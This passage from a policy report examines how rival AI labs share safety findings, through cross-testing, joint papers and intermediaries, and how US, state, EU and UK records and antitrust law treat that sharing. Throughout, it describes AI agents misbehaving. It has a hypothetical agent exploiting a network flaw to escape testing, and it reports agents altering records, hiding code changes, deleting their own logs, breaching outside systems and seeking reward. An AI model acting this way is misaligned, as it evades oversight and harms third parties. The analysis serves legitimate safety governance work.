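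Officially, the dispute did not end the safety work. The Decoder reported that Anthropic said it would keep allowing access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". TechBriefly (2025) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, and that Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

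But the exception is hard to police. Comparing how two models handle a request about self-harm is a safety test, but a product team may also learn from it which answers users will prefer. Even a test with no commercial purpose gives the tester thousands of a rival's answers, which it could use for distillation. The company that owns the model sees the requests but not how the tester uses the replies.

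### The agreement that fell through in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that report, gives the main terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests for vulnerabilities and dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models but not unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

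The promise not to keep data would have addressed distillation, at least in principle. But it would also have made testing harder, because testers need a record of a failure to study it, reproduce it and show it to the developer. The companies would have had to decide how long a tester could keep a transcript and what form of a finding the tester could keep after deleting it. The terms offered no deeper access than in 2025.

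*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that legal liability makes such agreements unstable. If a rival warns a company about a danger and the company goes ahead anyway, the warning becomes evidence against it in court. The first company to accept outside tests takes on this risk while its competitors avoid it, so he expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires it of everyone. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, likewise said the liability for ignoring a rival's warning would be "enormous".

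Companies already face this risk, because a warning from their own testers also creates a written record. Cross-testing probably increases it, since a company can't control how a competitor words a warning or who else sees it. But Ehsan was writing for investors and offers no evidence that liability ended these talks.

In July, Musk proposed a more ambitious plan in which leading developers would review one another's models before release and the government would step in only as a last resort. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, that Musk suggested starting with just a call every few weeks about safety and security. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, praised the idea of cross-testing. Review before release would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, but it would also let rivals see a product and learn its launch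 date early.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated their 2025 mutual exercise, and no larger group of developers appears to have completed one since. Developers can still test rivals' public models without a special agreement. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of misbehaving agents based on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The failures included altering records and hiding a change to a program's code. One-sided testing covers more companies than the 2025 exercise did, but the tester has only an ordinary customer's access, with the usual safeguards in place.

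### Publishing research together

Researchers at rival labs can also cooperate by writing papers together. In 2025, a group that included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect scheming. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

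This kind of work suits training failures, which are hard to share through the other channels because they reveal a lot about a lab's methods. A general theory can explain, without describing anyone's training run, why models begin to seek reward. A lab that reads it can then look for the problem in its own data. Anyone else can read it too, including developers that belong to no forum and have signed no agreement.

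A paper has to leave out whatever its authors' employers won't publish, which may include the most informative evidence on this subject. A theory of training, for example, is much more convincing if it predicts what happened in several companies' largest runs. A paper also takes months, so it is no use as an urgent warning, and companies can hardly publish the full details of a dangerous capability.

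Labs can also share their tests openly. Anthropic released materials from the 2025 exercise for others to use, and its *Alignment Science Blog* later introduced Petri, an open-source tool whose AI agents create test environments for other models. A rival can run such a test privately on an unreleased model without exposing the model to a competitor, but nobody else learns the result unless the rival reports it.

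### Direct and mediated exchange

On the public evidence, intermediaries have examined labs' models more deeply than rival labs have, although Felstead expected labs to share expertise more fully by dealing with each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models through an API, whereas AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for willingness to sabotage safety research. METR has read the raw reasoning of four companies' internal models. A rival's engineers might understand a training log better than AISI or METR would, which is also why a lab would hesitate to show them one.

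Direct exchange should be faster once an agreement is in place. Two engineers could discuss a new jailbreak the afternoon it is found, without an intermediary to screen or sanitise it. Reaching an agreement is slow because lawyers have to settle liability, data and what competition law allows. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to reach its agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic never completed theirs.

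A lab that deals directly with a rival gives up anonymity, because the recipient knows who sent the finding. It is also more exposed to retaliation. If Anthropic published a harsh report on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could answer with one on Claude or restrict Anthropic's access. An intermediary can lose its access too, but it has no competing product for the company to criticize in return.

The threat of retaliation can encourage thorough testing, because a lab that runs only token tests can expect the same in return. Askell and colleagues hoped repeated dealings would create this kind of pressure. The threat could also lead both sides to be lenient with each other. There was little sign of this in 2025, when Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI published examples of its own models helping with deception. Ehsan nevertheless warns that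 two dominant labs could end up certifying each other, which would keep out smaller competitors without making AI much safer.

Direct exchange also reaches fewer companies. Each of *n* companies has *n* − 1 possible partners, and each agreement covers two companies, so linking every pair requires

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

agreements. With an intermediary, each company needs only one.

| Companies | Agreements between every pair | Agreements with one intermediary |
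|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

Six companies would therefore need 15 agreements. Since each partner tests the other, a full round would involve 30 sets of tests. The companies could not simply share findings along a chain of fewer agreements, because a lab usually can't pass one rival's confidential findings to another. The six could all sign a single contract instead, as the Forum's members did, but they would then need somebody to administer it and settle disputes. Under separate agreements, a seventh company would have to persuade all six competitors to sign with it, and a small developer may have little to offer them.

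## Legal protection for safety information given to governments and industry bodies

Whichever channel a lab uses, its lawyers will want to know who could later obtain the information it shares. Suppose a coding agent learned in training that fetching answers from the internet raised its score. During a test, it exploited an unknown flaw in the lab's network software to get online, and an engineer stopped it before it did any harm. The lab writes a short report on the flaw, the training method and the escape, and gives copies to CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum.

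No single law prevents all the ways the lab's report to CAISI could be disclosed or used against the lab. A journalist could request the report under public records law, and someone suing the lab could demand it through a court. Another agency might ask for a copy, and a regulator might use it to penalise the lab. A rival could try several of these routes to learn about the training method.

### The journalist's request

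The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person", where "person" includes companies.

For decades, most courts treated such information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open what happens without a promise, so a written one from CAISI would put the lab in a safer position.

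The exemption probably covers the training method, but it is less clear whether it covers the escape. In 2023, a federal appeals court considered whether the government could withhold the names of companies connected with an execution drug. It held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could have commercial consequences. A lab that fears only embarrassment therefore has a weaker claim to the exemption.

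The words "obtained from a person" create another gap because they cover the lab's report but not necessarily the results of CAISI's own tests on the lab's model. The law on cooperative research agreements, the type CAISI signed with OpenMined, can protect such results for up to five years. A developer would benefit from asking for the same terms.

The Trade Secrets Act supports the exemption by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and similar business information without legal authority. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The lab can't sue under this act, but it can ask a court to review a decision to release its report. The act restricts sharing within government less, because other laws often authorise it. Neither law stops a regulator from acting on the information in the report.

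### Two stronger federal schemes

Congress has gone further for two kinds of security information. A 2002 law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. The president had proposed only an exemption from records requests, and a House committee added several protections that industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks on computer systems and weaknesses in them.

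The table shows how each law would treat the lab's report if the report qualified. The sources are the U.S. Code (2024) for the 2002 law and the U.S. Code for the 2015 act.

| Who wants the report | 2002 infrastructure law | 2015 act |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Cannot get the report or the lab's name through a records request | Cannot get the report through a records request |
| Person suing the lab | Cannot use the report directly in a civil case without the lab's written consent, if the lab submitted it in good faith | Cannot sue the lab for sharing the report, but can sue over the escape |
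| Another agency | May use it to protect infrastructure or investigate a crime | May use it for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing deaths or prosecuting espionage |
| Regulator | Cannot use it directly in a civil case | Cannot use it to regulate the lab's lawful activities, but may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules |
| Rival | May see a government warning based on it, without the source or proprietary details | Gains no right to use the lab's trade secrets |

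The 2002 law covers only one agency, the Department of Homeland Security, which leaves a serious gap for AI companies. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, so a report sent there gets none of these protections. The lab could send its report to Homeland Security, marked with the statement the law requires, but the experts who test AI models work at CAISI. The law also allows an information-sharing organisation to submit material for its members, and the Forum might be able to do this if it met the legal definition.

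The word "directly" may also allow indirect uses of a report. A lawyer who read about the escape could not produce the report in court, but could perhaps use it to work out which of the lab's own records to demand. The law doesn't restrict information that somebody obtains independently.

The 2015 act's ban on regulatory use binds federal, state and local governments and covers enforcement. But it protects only lawful activities, and the U.S. Code preserves any duty to report under another law. If the escape also met a state's threshold for mandatory reporting, the lab would have to file a second report with that state, without the act's protection.

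A company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically generally has to use Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits over sharing it. A lab that emailed CAISI instead might lack that protection.

A federal agency relying on the act to serve as an intermediary couldn't apply a reciprocity rule, because the act gives agencies no authority to make their warnings conditional on a company's own contributions. The act also creates no duty to act on a warning. This partly addresses the fear that a rival's warning will become evidence against the company that received it, but a court could still find such a duty under ordinary negligence law.

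### Which AI findings the 2015 act covers

A finding qualifies as a cyber threat indicator if it is necessary to describe, for example, a security vulnerability or a way of defeating a security control. The U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data.

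Congress wrote these definitions with hackers in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. No court appears to have settled how it applies to AI models, so the table gives only the most likely reading.

| Finding | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network flaw that let the agent escape | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
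| Jailbreak that makes an agent leak a user's files | Yes | It defeats a security control and exposes data |
| Filter that stops people hijacking an agent | Probably | It is a defensive measure |
| Jailbreak that produces advice on weapons | Unclear | It defeats a safeguard, but the danger is to people rather than to a computer system |
| Distillation of a rival's model | Unclear | The definition excludes actions that only breach consumer terms of service |
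| High score on a test of biological knowledge | Probably not | It describes an ability, not a threat to a system |
| Training method that encouraged the escape | Probably not | It explains the agent's behaviour, but nobody needs it to identify the flaw |

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the law's current definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add new ones, for example on distillation attacks.

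The lab might therefore split its report, sharing the network flaw under the 2015 act and the training method separately under a promise of confidentiality. The training method would have the weaker protection, although it is the part a rival would most want to see.

### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Companies lost its protection from lawsuits, records requests and regulators' use of the information they shared, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that this might discourage sharing. Goodwin's *CISA 2015 lapses with reauthorization uncertain* (2025) advised companies to check their contracts and consider whether other exemptions could protect them instead.

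Congress has since renewed the act for short periods, with further lapses. A renewal in 2026 was retroactive to the original expiry date (Brown, *Congress reauthorizes CISA 2015 through September but then what*). That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have counted on it at the time. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

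In early December, the act was therefore in force but about to expire again. Information that companies share before it lapses stays protected afterwards, so a report sent on 10 December would still be protected even if one sent on 12 December had no protection.

A longer renewal has support in both parties. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act by ten years, and 35 business groups have urged Congress to adopt that extension. The Senate version leaves it out, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long extension to include limits on how the government deals with social media companies. His objection has little to do with threat information, but a lab planning a sharing programme still has to allow for it.

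### State laws

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers reports from employees who raise concerns, and the summaries that large developers submit about the risks of using their models internally. It is simpler than the federal exemption because a lab doesn't have to prove that any of these documents contain commercial secrets.

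The protection mainly keeps incident reports from the public. The Office and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the lab cannot veto the transfer. The law also lacks the 2015 act's ban on regulatory use, so the attorney general could presumably use a report to enforce SB 53. From 2027, the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, but there are so few developers that readers may be able to guess which one a summary describes.

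A near miss may not qualify for the special exemption, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly by actual harm. The definition does include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If the agent's escape did not meet the definition and the lab reported it anyway, the exemption would probably not apply, and the lab would have to argue that the report contained trade secrets or fell under another general exemption.

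The same problem arises for voluntary reports that fall outside New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also regulate frontier developers. The general records laws in both states demand more of a company than *Argus Leader* does:

| State | When general records law protects a company's information |
|---|---|
| New York | It is a trade secret, or disclosure would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. Another exemption covers information that would endanger the security of computer systems. |
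| Illinois | The company claimed confidentiality when it supplied the information, and disclosure would cause it competitive harm. |

The lab could probably meet either test for its training method. It would have more trouble meeting them for its account of the escape, because disclosure would mainly harm its reputation. If the lab sent the full report to several states, the report's secrecy would depend largely on the state with the weakest protection.

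### The European Union and Britain

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A journalist can still request documents from the Commission under separate rules on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

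The article restricts who may see a report, but doesn't stop the Commission from using it against the company that sent it. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees them and investigates breaches of the act. A lab therefore can't treat a report to the AI Office like a private conversation with CAISI, which has no power to fine it.

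Article 78 also has exceptions. It doesn't limit warnings between authorities or duties to provide information under criminal law. Its protection of trade secrets doesn't apply in cases set out in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when somebody reveals misconduct to protect the public interest.

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. Four exemptions are relevant:

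- **Information given in confidence** is exempt if the company could successfully sue over its release. Courts take the public interest into account when they decide that. This exemption covers what a lab tells the institute, but not generally what the institute finds out by testing.
- **Commercial interests** can protect test results too, but the institute must release them if the public interest in disclosure is greater.
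- **National security** is subject to the same balance.
- **Security bodies** have an absolute exemption for information that they supply or that relates to them. These bodies include GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre.

The lab's report would fit the first exemption well if the institute had agreed to keep it confidential. But these exemptions only cover requests from the public. They include no ban on regulatory use like the one in the 2015 act, so the lab would need to settle with UK AISI whether the institute may pass the report to a regulator.

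### The copy held by the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a private organisation, so a journalist can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get the report from it. It also plays no part in compulsory incident reporting, which keeps it at some distance from regulators. But if the Forum passes the report to a federal agency, the agency's copy becomes open to records requests, subject to the Act's exemptions.

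What protects the Forum's copy is mainly the members' sharing agreement, and a contract between private companies can't override a court order.

If the agent had reached another company's servers before the engineer stopped it, that company might have sued the lab. The company's lawyers could then have subpoenaed the Forum for the lab's report and for every other member's reports of similar escapes, to show that the whole industry knew of the danger. Pooling findings could therefore expose companies that had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

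The Forum could ask the court to narrow the demand or to let only the opposing lawyers see the documents. American courts often grant such orders for trade secrets. But a judge may still require disclosure if the case can't proceed fairly without the evidence. Disclosure is riskier when the opponent is a rival, because even outside lawyers who promise secrecy may later advise their client on related matters.

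Government investigators and congressional committees can also demand the information. Contracts often require the recipient to notify the source before handing it over, which gives the source time to object, but a criminal investigator may be able to forbid the notice.

Sharing can also destroy legal privilege, which normally keeps conversations between a lawyer and a client out of court. If the lab attached its lawyer's advice on who was liable for the escape, showing it to competitors would probably end the privilege. An exception exists for parties with a common legal interest, but a shared interest in safer models may not be enough. The lab should leave legal advice out of the report. The facts of the escape were never privileged, so the lab can't protect them by having a lawyer write them down.

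The 2015 act helps only in part. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share cyber threat indicators with one another, and it contains an antitrust clause. It also requires recipients to respect the source's lawful restrictions on the material, which supports the Forum's limits on use. But its rule that sharing doesn't waive privilege or trade-secret protection applies to information given to the federal government, and the act has no such rule for information given to an industry body.

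No US statute specifically protects AI safety findings held by a private intermediary. A law on compulsory cyber incident reports could be a model for one. According to PolicyRisk, a compliant report can't by itself be the basis for a lawsuit, and opponents in court can't obtain or use material that a company created only to prepare the report. If Congress gave voluntary AI safety reports the same protection, the Forum's copy would be much harder to use in a lawsuit, but the company suing over the agent's intrusion could still use the lab's original logs.

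Until then, the Forum could reduce the risk by deleting each report soon after delivering it, although it would have to stop deleting relevant material once it expected a lawsuit. Secure enclaves and cryptographic pooling also reduce the risk, because the intermediary never has readable reports to hand over. With either approach, the labs would still have their own copies.

### Secrecy and accountability

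Confidentiality can hide wrongdoing. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous model could give the government a report on it, label the report confidential and not tell its customers about the danger.

The American laws limit this protection in several ways. They generally protect the copy that the government receives, but an injured customer can still seek the company's own records in court. A company that submits a report under the 2002 law must still meet any separate duty to report, and Congress may see the report. The 2015 act preserves whistleblower protections and allows courts to require disclosure in criminal cases.

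An injured customer has to suspect a problem before going to court. Public records requests can reveal problems that nobody suspects, but not if safety reports are completely exempt from them. The public loses little if a new jailbreak stays secret until the labs have fixed it, but much more if no one discloses that a model has already hurt people. A law could therefore protect reports of near misses and vulnerabilities fully, but protect reports of actual harm only temporarily.

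Defenders of confidentiality reply that without it, companies will stop reporting and the public will learn even less. Daniel (2025) warned in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* that letting the 2015 act lapse would considerably harm cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service also thought companies might become less willing to share information.

In October 2026, a year after the first lapse, however, Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or doing more. Short renewals kept the protections in force for much of that year, so his account doesn't isolate the effect of losing them. But it suggests that companies with established relationships will tolerate some legal risk, while newcomers are more easily put off. Most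 channels for AI safety findings are new, so they may depend more on legal protection than the older cybersecurity groups do.

Labs also have to consider how regulators treat companies that disclose their failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

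Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

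These reports do not show that the companies' openness caused the planned investigations. The Commission might have heard about the breaches from the victims, and a regulator could hardly ignore the news that AI agents had broken into four organisations. The disclosures were also public, so the case provides little evidence of how well Article 78 protects a confidential report.

The case may still make labs more cautious about reporting incidents. A lawyer advising a lab on whether to report the coding agent's escape will see that two companies disclosed incidents and now face possible fines, whatever the reason. The lawyer may recommend reporting only what the law requires, which would leave out many near misses.

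Regulators could reduce this fear by promising not to use a voluntary report as evidence against the lab that submitted it, while remaining free to investigate the event by other means. Some aviation reporting schemes go further and offer immunity from certain penalties. This promise is hard to keep if the same officials receive reports and bring cases, because an official who has read about the escape will know where to look. A separate body without enforcement powers could receive the reports instead, as CAISI and UK AISI already do for test results. The AI Office would then learn about a near miss only if the lab agreed, the law required it, or the body found a risk too serious to keep confidential.

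## When competition law permits rivals to share safety information

After a lab's lawyers establish who could obtain a report, they must decide whether the lab may share it with competitors. Agreements between rivals draw scrutiny under competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, because companies that cooperate may stop competing. Labs can still lawfully share much safety information. The legal risk grows as the information gets closer to a lab's commercial plans, and it is greatest when labs agree to hold back their models.

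### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement, which can be informal, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model doesn't break Section 1.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or automatically. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The court doesn't ask whether the companies had good reasons, because such agreements almost always harm customers. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which usually has three steps:

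1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by improving their products.
3. The plaintiff shows that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

A competition lawsuit against labs for sharing a jailbreak would probably fail at the first step. If it got further, the labs could argue that sharing makes their products safer, which customers value.

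Developers would have more trouble defending an agreement to pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgement that competition produces better outcomes. Courts therefore seem unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one industry, although he thinks the scale of AI's risks might persuade some judges.

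If companies lose a competition case, their customers can recover three times their losses. In an invented example, 10 million subscribers who each overpaid by $1 a month for a year would have lost $120 million, and the court would award them $360 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum.

### How information alone can reduce competition

Rivals can break Section 1 without agreeing on prices, because an arrangement to exchange information is itself an agreement. Suppose lab A plans to release a model in June because it expects lab B to release one in July. If A learns through a safety forum that B won't be ready until October, A can wait until September without losing customers and keep charging for its old model in the meantime. The public then gets a better model three months later than planned, even though B promised nothing.

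Developer A might use those three months to test its model more thoroughly. The delay that harms competition could then improve safety, which makes the two aims hard to reconcile.

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, considering how many companies compete in the market and what they exchange. Sharing is riskier when the information is secret, covers current figures or future plans rather than old data, or comes from one company rather than an average. In 1921, the Supreme Court condemned a scheme in which hardwood producers exchanged detailed reports on their sales and stocks while their association urged them not to produce too much. Four years later, it allowed flooring manufacturers to pool information on costs and past sales, which their association made widely available.

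Both schemes ran through an industry association, so using an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. If the Frontier Model Forum collected its members' release dates and passed them on to the other members, the effect on competition would be the same as if the members had told one another directly. An intermediary reduces the legal risk when it removes dates, costs and plans from a finding before passing it on.

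Membership rules can also break competition law. In 1945, the US Supreme Court struck down by-laws of the Associated Press, a pool through which newspapers shared news, because they let members keep out their own competitors. A safety pool is less likely to break the law if it admits any developer that meets published conditions. Those conditions could include a reciprocity rule, as long as a small developer could realistically satisfy it.

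### Five cases, from the least to the most risky

No court appears to have ruled on whether rivals may share AI safety findings. The ranking below applies the general principles to five cases.

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk | Main reason | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak | Very low | It describes a flaw, and fixing it improves the product | Leave out product plans |
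| Share an evaluation method | Low | Labs can use the same test and still compete on the results | Let any developer use the method, and leave each free to adopt a stricter one |
| Share a training failure | Moderate | It may reveal what a rival is working on | Describe past runs, and leave out budgets and current projects |
| Share a release date | High | Rivals can adjust their own plans to it | Don't share it |
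| Agree to pause | Very high | It limits output, so a court may find it illegal *per se* | Let each lab decide alone, or have the government require the pause |

Sharing an evaluation method carries more legal risk if the labs also agree that none of them will test more strictly than the others, because they would then no longer be competing on safety. Evaluation scores are also more commercially sensitive than methods, especially for unreleased models.

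The legal risk of sharing information about a training failure depends heavily on what the recipients do next. If three labs learn that a certain reward teaches models to cheat, each may sensibly stop using it, but if they agree to abandon a whole line of research, they have limited competition in innovation. A clean team would be safer releasing its findings and letting each developer decide how to respond.

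Labs can often separate a finding from the commercial detail around it. A warning that a lab's upcoming model can write working exploits is just as useful to a rival's testers if it leaves out the launch date.

### Warning a rival and agreeing to stop

If lab A tells lab B that a certain kind of training made A's model better at designing biological weapons, B can lawfully decide on its own to stop similar training. But if B offers to stop on the condition that A does too, and A accepts, they have an agreement to limit output. A court could also infer an agreement from their behaviour, for example if both labs paused on the same terms shortly after a private meeting.

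In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers, alleging that they had delayed pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing and installing them. The companies had also shared patents on the equipment without charging one another royalties, which looks like cooperation for the public good. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, and high if all the labs sign a contract to pause. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and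 triggers the pauses. He thinks the labs could defend this version more easily, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

It is hard to design a pause that avoids the legal problem, because a pause needs firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties to work, and all of these help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Felstead's simplest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since companies obeying it aren't conspiring.

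Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes two milder forms of delay that raise the same problem. Labs might agree to give the US government more than 30 days to examine new models before release, or to limit powerful models to trusted customers at first so that foreign companies can't quickly copy them. Either plan could benefit the public but still look like an agreement to restrict output.

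### The withdrawn safety zone for surveys

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, once gave companies a numerical test for pooling data. In their 1996 policy statements on health care, they said that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

- A third party, such as a government agency, a consultant or a trade association, managed the survey.
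- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published figure.
- No provider's data made up more than 25% of a figure, on a weighted basis.
- Nobody could work out from the results what a particular provider charged or paid.

Companies in other industries also used the test as a guide. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, arguing among other things that data analysis and pricing algorithms had made older data more revealing. The FTC withdrew them that July. Even before the withdrawal, missing a condition did not make a survey illegal. Meeting all the conditions still makes a survey less risky today.

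A market with about six frontier developers would only just fit within these limits. Suppose the Forum's six members have seen 30, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 7 cases of agents deleting their own logs. The lab with 30 cases accounts for 38% of the total of 79. To bring its share down to 25%, the other five would need 90 cases instead of 49. The Forum could instead publish the average of the labs' rates, weighting each lab equally.

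| Published figure | Labs contributing | Largest share | Within the old limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 6 | 38% | No, one lab dominates |
| Average rate, equal weights | 6 | 17% | Yes |
| Average rate, one lab stays out | 5 | 20% | Yes |
| Average rate, two labs stay out | 4 | 25% | No, too few labs |

Any two of the six labs could therefore stop the Forum from publishing by declining to take part. The last condition could be hard to meet even if all six take part, because each lab can still subtract its own figure.

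The agencies wrote these conditions for information about prices and wages, not jailbreaks. A warning about a jailbreak would be useless if it had to wait three months. The old conditions are a more useful guide for figures with commercial value, such as what each lab spends on safety testing or how much computing power it uses.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the two agencies published broader *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which had their own safety zones. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered research collaborations that left at least three other independent research efforts able and willing to do similar work. Two labs working together might have met the research condition, because the Forum's other four members would remain. A collaboration of all six would have had to count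 outsiders, such as SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers, as the other efforts. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal *per se*.

The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reports that they did so because the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, dissented.

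Early in 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, asked them to address cooperation on AI security. That summer, Just Security reported that the agencies had issued no guidance on such cooperation, and the inquiry does not appear to have produced replacement guidelines since. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

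Labs have other ways to get some protection. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. They can also notify the agencies of a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts then judge the project by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. This law doesn't cover agreements to restrict output.

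Just Security objects that reviews often take months, and that engineers who have just found a flaw can't wait for a formal contract. This is a good objection when two engineers want to compare notes on the day they find a jailbreak, but it is weaker for a permanent channel, because a body such as the Forum could have its rules reviewed once and then operate under them. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

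### The exemption bills

Congress has removed this kind of uncertainty before. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, and issued a statement that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then provided that sharing threat information for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". The act does not permit price fixing, or exchanges of price information, customer lists and future competitive plans, so a lab could rely on it to share a network flaw but not a release date.

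The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would do something similar for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Nine representatives from both parties sponsored the companion bill, which went to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026)). According to Just Security, the bill covers six kinds of risk:

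- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including distillation, where this significantly threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
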